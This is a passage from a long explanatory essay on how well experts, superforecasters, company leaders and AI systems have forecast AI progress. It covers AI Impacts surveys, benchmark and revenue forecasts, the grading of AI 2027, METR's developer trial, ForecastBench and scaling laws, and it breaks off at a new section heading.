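### Every task, but not every job

The last column of the table shows a larger effect of wording. In every survey, respondents have expected full automation to become possible between 56 and 104 years after HLMI. Yet it should become possible no later than HLMI, because jobs are made of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job.

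AI Impacts doesn't know why. One difference is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. But this can explain the whole gap only if researchers think such a disruption is quite likely. Suppose they think full automation by 2116 has an 85% chance without disruption. For the overall chance to be 50%, they would have to see about a 41% chance of a disruption that prevents it altogether.

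The order of the questions probably matters more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured a robot surgeon will think automating "all occupations" is harder than somebody who has read an abstract definition. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents gave the date when they expected employers to replace workers, despite instructions not to.

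None of these explanations shows which date to believe. Thinking about particular jobs may correct a careless answer, or it may make people focus on obstacles one at a time and forget that AI could overcome many of them together. Quoting only 2042 as the date AI researchers expect is incomplete, because the same survey also supports 2098.

A less demanding definition produces much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already exists or expected it within five years,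 at least 18% must have thought that the breakthrough has already happened or will happen by about 2031. This was a small online poll, so the exact percentages mean little.

### Who answers

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

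With so few replies, a modest difference in willingness to answer can distort the result. Suppose 40% of researchers expect HLMI by 2045. If 14% of them reply but only 7% of the others do, the overall response rate is about 10%, but 57% of respondents expect HLMI by 2045. AI Impacts checked for such differences in its earlier surveys and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This makes bias from observable differences, such as where people work, less likely, but it doesn't show whether researchers who expected HLMI sooner were more likely to reply.

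The bias could make the dates earlier or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find addresses, so its latest survey probably includes too few of their staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth. Company staff know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, but their money and careers also depend on rapid progress. Including more of them would probably make the dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

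In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. A change in who publishes at the conferences could therefore shift the overall forecast even if no researcher changed their mind.

The latest answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The expected date had moved up by five years in the 14 months before researchers gave those answers, so they may well give an even earlier date now.

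### Milestones that have come due

It is too early to check the HLMI forecasts, but the dates forecast for some smaller milestones have passed. AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, within a year, build a system to do it. The table compares four forecasts from the 2016 survey with what happened.

| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
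| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | about 2022 | No robot did so by then |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at secondary school | about 2026 | Chatbots could do so by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates | about 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in November 2025; the best human entrant had 90 |

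DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested its system on the 2024 Putnam contest, whose questions had been public for almost a year, and reported the score itself. Even if that score is discounted somewhat, the researchers' 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late. By 2023 respondents had revised their forecast and expected a machine to match the best Putnam entrants within ten years.

These four tasks suggest that the errors depended on the kind of work, though they are not a random sample. Researchers expected robots to fold clothes almost thirty years before machines could match the best students at mathematics, but machines matched the students first. The researchers may have judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. Folding a shirt is easy for a person, but the cloth can take countless shapes, and robots have far fewer examples to learn from than programs that work with text.

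Forecasts about whole jobs are harder to score than forecasts about single tasks. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that truck driving would be automated by about 2027. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Running a service on one highway is also far short of automating the whole occupation. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected automating truck driving to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

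Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of being able to write a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician by then. The hardest tasks were in mathematics. Respondents thought it would take 22 years, until about 2045, before AI could prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until about 2050, before it could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have so far solved one.

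### The mathematics claims of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium problems asks whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth or can break down. On 6 October the company published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a new result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects. Both concern Millennium problems, but the first would fall short of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the second covers only a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

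Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the definitions in the file. People still have to check that those definitions match what mathematicians mean by the problem. OpenAI warns that the results it has not put into Lean could contain errors.

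As of October 2026, the Navier–Stokes result is a company's claim, and no Millennium problem counts as solved by AI. The Clay Institute awards a prize only if mathematicians generally accept a solution at least two years after it appears in a suitable publication, so this one could not qualify before late 2028. The survey question, however, is only whether AI can solve such a problem, and wide agreement among specialists would be enough to settle it.

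Some mathematicians are already worried about their profession. Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who has spent his career on equations of this general type, points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement refers to "future releases". He also cites a *Le Monde* article whose headline quotes the complaint that the company has "annihilated" a field of research. Such reactions show that mathematicians take the work seriously, but they don't establish that the proofs are correct.

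If specialists accept the Navier–Stokes result, AI will have reached the milestone about 24 years before the survey's even-odds date. That would be a large error, but someone who expected even odds after 27 years, with the same chance every year, would still have given it about a 7% chance of happening within the first three. The lower milestone, publishable theorems, may be more secure because it doesn't depend on any single proof. But it is more demanding than it looks, because the full question requires AI to think of such theorems itself and prove them routinely.

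Researchers disagreed widely about this even a year before the claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. If the proof holds, their Brier scores on that question will be 0.04 and 0.49.

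## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress since 2021?

AI Impacts' respondents mostly gave dates that nobody can check yet. Since 2021 several groups have asked for forecasts about the next few years, such as what AI systems will score on a benchmark or what AI companies will earn. Many of these forecasts can now be checked. Those about benchmarks and revenue were more often too low than too high. Some heads of AI companies, and some programmers using AI tools, expected too much.

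### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site where forecasters compete for prize money. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of these were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The third tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could recognise objects in pictures altered to fool them.

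| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% for that date would have been too high, but the forecast for 2025 would still have been far too low.

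The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They had given only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% even by then.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the second round of forecasts, including his own. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but gave a median of only 72.5% for MMLU. Steinhardt had pointed out a year earlier that combining two published techniques should already give 74.2%.

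Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts from a 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence about who forecasts best because it rests on two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts by whether they agreed with Metaculus' newer ones.

He had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did, but he based that on hallway conversations. He suspects that the experts did better in the tournament partly because they had to write down numbers, with a little money at stake, and partly because people who volunteer to forecast tend to be better at it.

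### The 2022 tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
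| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

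The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate questions. They expected faster change in each case. They may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because they generally expect a lot from new technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for MATH, and a trend line drawn in early 2022 would have missed the jump from 7% to 50%.

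### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asked people to forecast the next year's AI progress. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than AI Impacts' respondents did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the AI Digest forecasts.

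| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

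These forecasts were much better than the ones from 2021. The FrontierMath forecast, which looks the most impressive, was easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model had raised the best score to 24%. Some people thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Forecasters argued that companies were training their models specifically for it and that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum. Both points were reasonable, but the median forecast of 88% was a lot to expect. When Epoch AI combined the results of all the models it had tested, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them.

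Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, and the forecasters had to predict OpenAI's caution as well as its models' abilities.

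They did worse on revenue, expecting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, when it actually reached $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the combined figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But the main error was underestimating growth. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given $19 billion at most even from Epoch AI's figure, but revenue rose from that figure by a factor of 4.8.

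They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This unusually enthusiastic group underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but a few have already had surprising results.

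The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey question about the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The progress was real, but it involved only a few problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems.

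The panel was also too cautious about time horizons, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 it forecast the longest time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR, which measures these horizons, added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

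The institute described three possible worlds in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and first reported that experts gave the rapid one a 23% chance. This was one of the panel's best-known results, but Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected to how the institute had framed the question. Panelists had to say which scenario would be closest to reality, so the 23% didn't measure the chance that everything in the rapid scenario would happen.

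Critics then noticed a more basic problem. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how probable each scenario was. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, an expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" could be certain that most of it would not. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. Nobody can turn this figure into a probability without asking the experts again.

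Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, has scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months the most, and that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel, since only 23% of its experts had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

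Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of the year may prove too high. He notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

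Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a reason to expect a rise from 10% to 12%, when he should have expected the score to double again, to 20%. His correction only works for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

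### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate programming and then AI research, and build machines far more capable than people within about three years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a similar forecast in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that earlier forecast as almost entirely right. It says he expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected more AI propaganda than there was. Scott Alexander, who made this assessment, helped write *AI 2027*, so it is not independent.

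In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and compared the pace of real events with the story's. For example, the story had OpenAI's value rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. The rise took until October, six months after publication, so by this measure the world moved at about a third of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 65% of the story's. At that pace, something the story places 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months.

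The 65% depends a good deal on how the group averaged its results. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than what AI could do. That is a fair reason, but people who didn't write the story might have weighted the categories differently.

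Some of AI 2027's predictions were close, such as its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion. Others were much too fast. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, up from 72% at publication. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the forecasters later judged the lead to be two months at most.

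The grade for time horizons depends on which of the group's curves is treated as the forecast. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of the group's model in which AI automates programming in March 2027, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. But the graph that the group first showed readers contained an error and rose faster, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted. The typical run reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The record would have to double more than five times between May and December to reach that level from Mythos' three hours.

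*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised its August estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70 and 90% of the pace in the story. Todd considers the story one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. However, it underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

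Whether 70 to 90% is a good score also depends on what the dates meant. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, says that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less likely story so that it could be more detailed. Todd describes the dates as the writers' most likely ones, which come earlier than their medians. Someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely year for a machine to arrive, but that it might easily arrive in the 2030s or later, should expect 2027 to be too early more often than not.

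### Promises from company leaders

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In 2020, Musk had told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Victor Taelin, who founded a small software company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that the company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, and the company did not have one by then.

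In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later it was writing far less than 90% of the world's code, but in October Amodei said his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so his supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. That allowance is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as predicted, although a one-year delay matters little to most people. Amodei's larger claims, such as that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, are not yet due.

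### The developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025 METR tested how much AI helped programmers. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Machine-learning researchers and economists expected savings of nearly 40%. The developers actually took 19% longer with AI. Afterward, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

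This trial was small (the 95% range for the added time was 2 to 39%) and tested early-2025 tools on code the developers already knew well, so it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general. The developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, which matters beyond this trial because many claims about AI's usefulness are based on asking people how much it helps them.

METR's later results are more favourable to AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, a follow-up published in February 2026 found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, they estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. Kokotajlo's own estimate is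 twice as fast, and he and his co-authors think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the gain.

The trial also changed the grading of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project published it before METR's results came out, and says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025. It put the speedup at the end of the year at only about the level it had originally assumed for the start. So forecasters could be roughly right about the next benchmark scores and still be wrong about how much AI was already helping people.

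### Do benchmark questions exaggerate progress?

Benchmarks are convenient to forecast because they produce a clear number. But companies can train their models for popular benchmarks, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's research problems give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas a real AI researcher may have to work within millions of lines of code.

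In Steinhardt's first round of forecasts, progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, which tested whether systems still worked on pictures altered to fool them. This ability matters a great deal in practice, but companies put less effort into it.

AI companies' revenue surprised forecasters, as test results did. Customers paid far more than almost anyone had predicted, including the people most excited about AI. Revenue is an imperfect measure too, since a company may buy AI tools before knowing whether they help, as METR's developers would have done. But customers who see no benefit should eventually stop paying.

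A benchmark's questions can also change after a forecast is made and before it is scored. When researchers checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark covering many subjects, they could verify only 668 without changes. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The same AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version. An accurate forecast of a model's score on the old questions could therefore be off by several points on the new ones.

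Smaller changes cause similar problems. The RE-Bench score for 2025 came from five of its seven tasks, and LiveCodeBench Pro regularly changes its problems. In August 2023 a system that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, well above June's record of 69.6%, and people argued about whether it should count. One person involved with the benchmark said it had always excluded calculators, because a program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer. Others saw no such rule in the Metaculus question. Organisers can prevent most of these disputes by saying in advance which version and tools count.

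### From next year's score to the next century

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to test whether accuracy on questions about the near future shows whose forecasts for 2050 or 2100 to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as the less accurate ones.

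This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for distant questions. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the participants were so similar in accuracy that chance could easily hide a real relationship. But the AI Digest survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, yet the two groups were about equally accurate for 2025.

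Short-term forecasts may not settle disputes about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well high benchmark scores predict a machine's ability to do real work. Two people who disagree about this could make identical forecasts for every benchmark next year, so the results wouldn't favour either of them.

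Questions about the effects of AI, such as its measured contribution to research or its share of working hours, would separate them better. The panel has begun to ask some. According to Todd, most of its forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

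### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about the near future and compares them with superforecasters. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or economic statistics, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

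The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and has several language models make forecasts, which another model then combines. The institute tested whether Cassi's overall score differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would appear about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test with few enough questions could fail to detect even a clearly worse system.

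Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, had already objected to such comparisons. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard each question was. Good Judgment adds that many questions are about things like financial data, where a computer's advantage is in looking up figures, not in judgment.

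Its article also quotes a panelist who worries that if enough systems try, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 5% chance of beating them by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Luck could therefore explain a single system in first place, but it is a less convincing explanation for why several companies' systems now score close to the superforecasters.

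Good Judgment's strongest evidence is now out of date. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in April superforecasters led on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Market questions often concern one-off events with little data, so they test judgment better. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

Other comparisons put the best human forecasters slightly ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from Metaculus, found that AI systems forecast better than the public but not as well as the site's professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) extended a trend in AI scores and estimated in July that the best systems would match top professionals in about six months. It reported that several people in the field expected this sooner, and that a few top superforecasters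 were no longer sure they could win.

In a survey of the institute's panel published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench mark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. If July's results hold up, all three dates were probably too late, although matching superforecasters is easier than beating them. The institute plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace those from 2024. Most ForecastBench questions will still be about the near future, and a system that predicts next month's share prices well may be no better than people at predicting which machines will exist in 2040.

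## Can the abilities of future AI models be calculated in advance?

Before training a large language model, AI companies can calculate quite accurately how well it will predict text. They use scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Calculating what the model will be able to do is much harder, and working out the year when a model will be able to replace a programmer is harder still.

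### Predicting the error

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The error on each guess is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these errors. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

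loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

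The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. It predicts a lower loss, 1.94, for a model a quarter of that size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes a similar amount of compute. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. The formula's exact numbers are uncertain, however. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and estimated the floor on the loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. This changes the predictions little for models like those in the data, but considerably more for much larger ones.

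OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, loss = a × C^b + c, where C is training compute and b is negative, to small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the formula to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret. Other companies plan their training runs in much the same way.

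Extrapolating from small models works better than an experience curve because the company controls the experiment. It can train a dozen small models with the same recipe, changing only the scale, whereas a solar forecaster has only one price history to learn from. The formula is reliable only while the recipe stays the same.

### From error to ability

Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.81 for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, which would require a hundred times the compute. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from Chinchilla's 14% to 16%. Nobody could tell from those percentages whether the larger model can write a working program.

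OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems. The forecast was close for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also reported a test on which extrapolation would have failed badly. Each question describes a bet that lost and asks whether it had been worth taking, given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they judged the bet by its result, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

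*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected many cases in which models improved suddenly with scale. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved steeply.

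Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in models' abilities often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98% in successive models, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. The models improve steadily, but their scores stay near zero at first and then rise sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

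I think this shows that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model.

A sudden jump in a test score can matter even if a smoother measure shows steady improvement, since a customer who wants a correct sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. One way to forecast the score is to measure the smoother quantity in small models, extend the trend to larger ones, and calculate the score from that. This doesn't always help. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even on a smooth measure such as the Brier score.

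The two-step method has had mixed results. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted a model's loss on the answers to a test, then converted that loss into a score. Using small models that took about 1% of the compute of the larger ones, they predicted two larger models' scores to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by about 7 points on average on four others. In a 2025 review of published data, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that harmless-looking changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

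Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The loss on ordinary text doesn't measure the improvement this brings. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues showed in 2025 that this improvement can also be predicted. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the earlier part of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, and correctly predicted the success rate in the later part. But they measured success on problems like those in the training data, so their result is only weak evidence that success at other kinds of work can be predicted.

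### Why a straight line misleads

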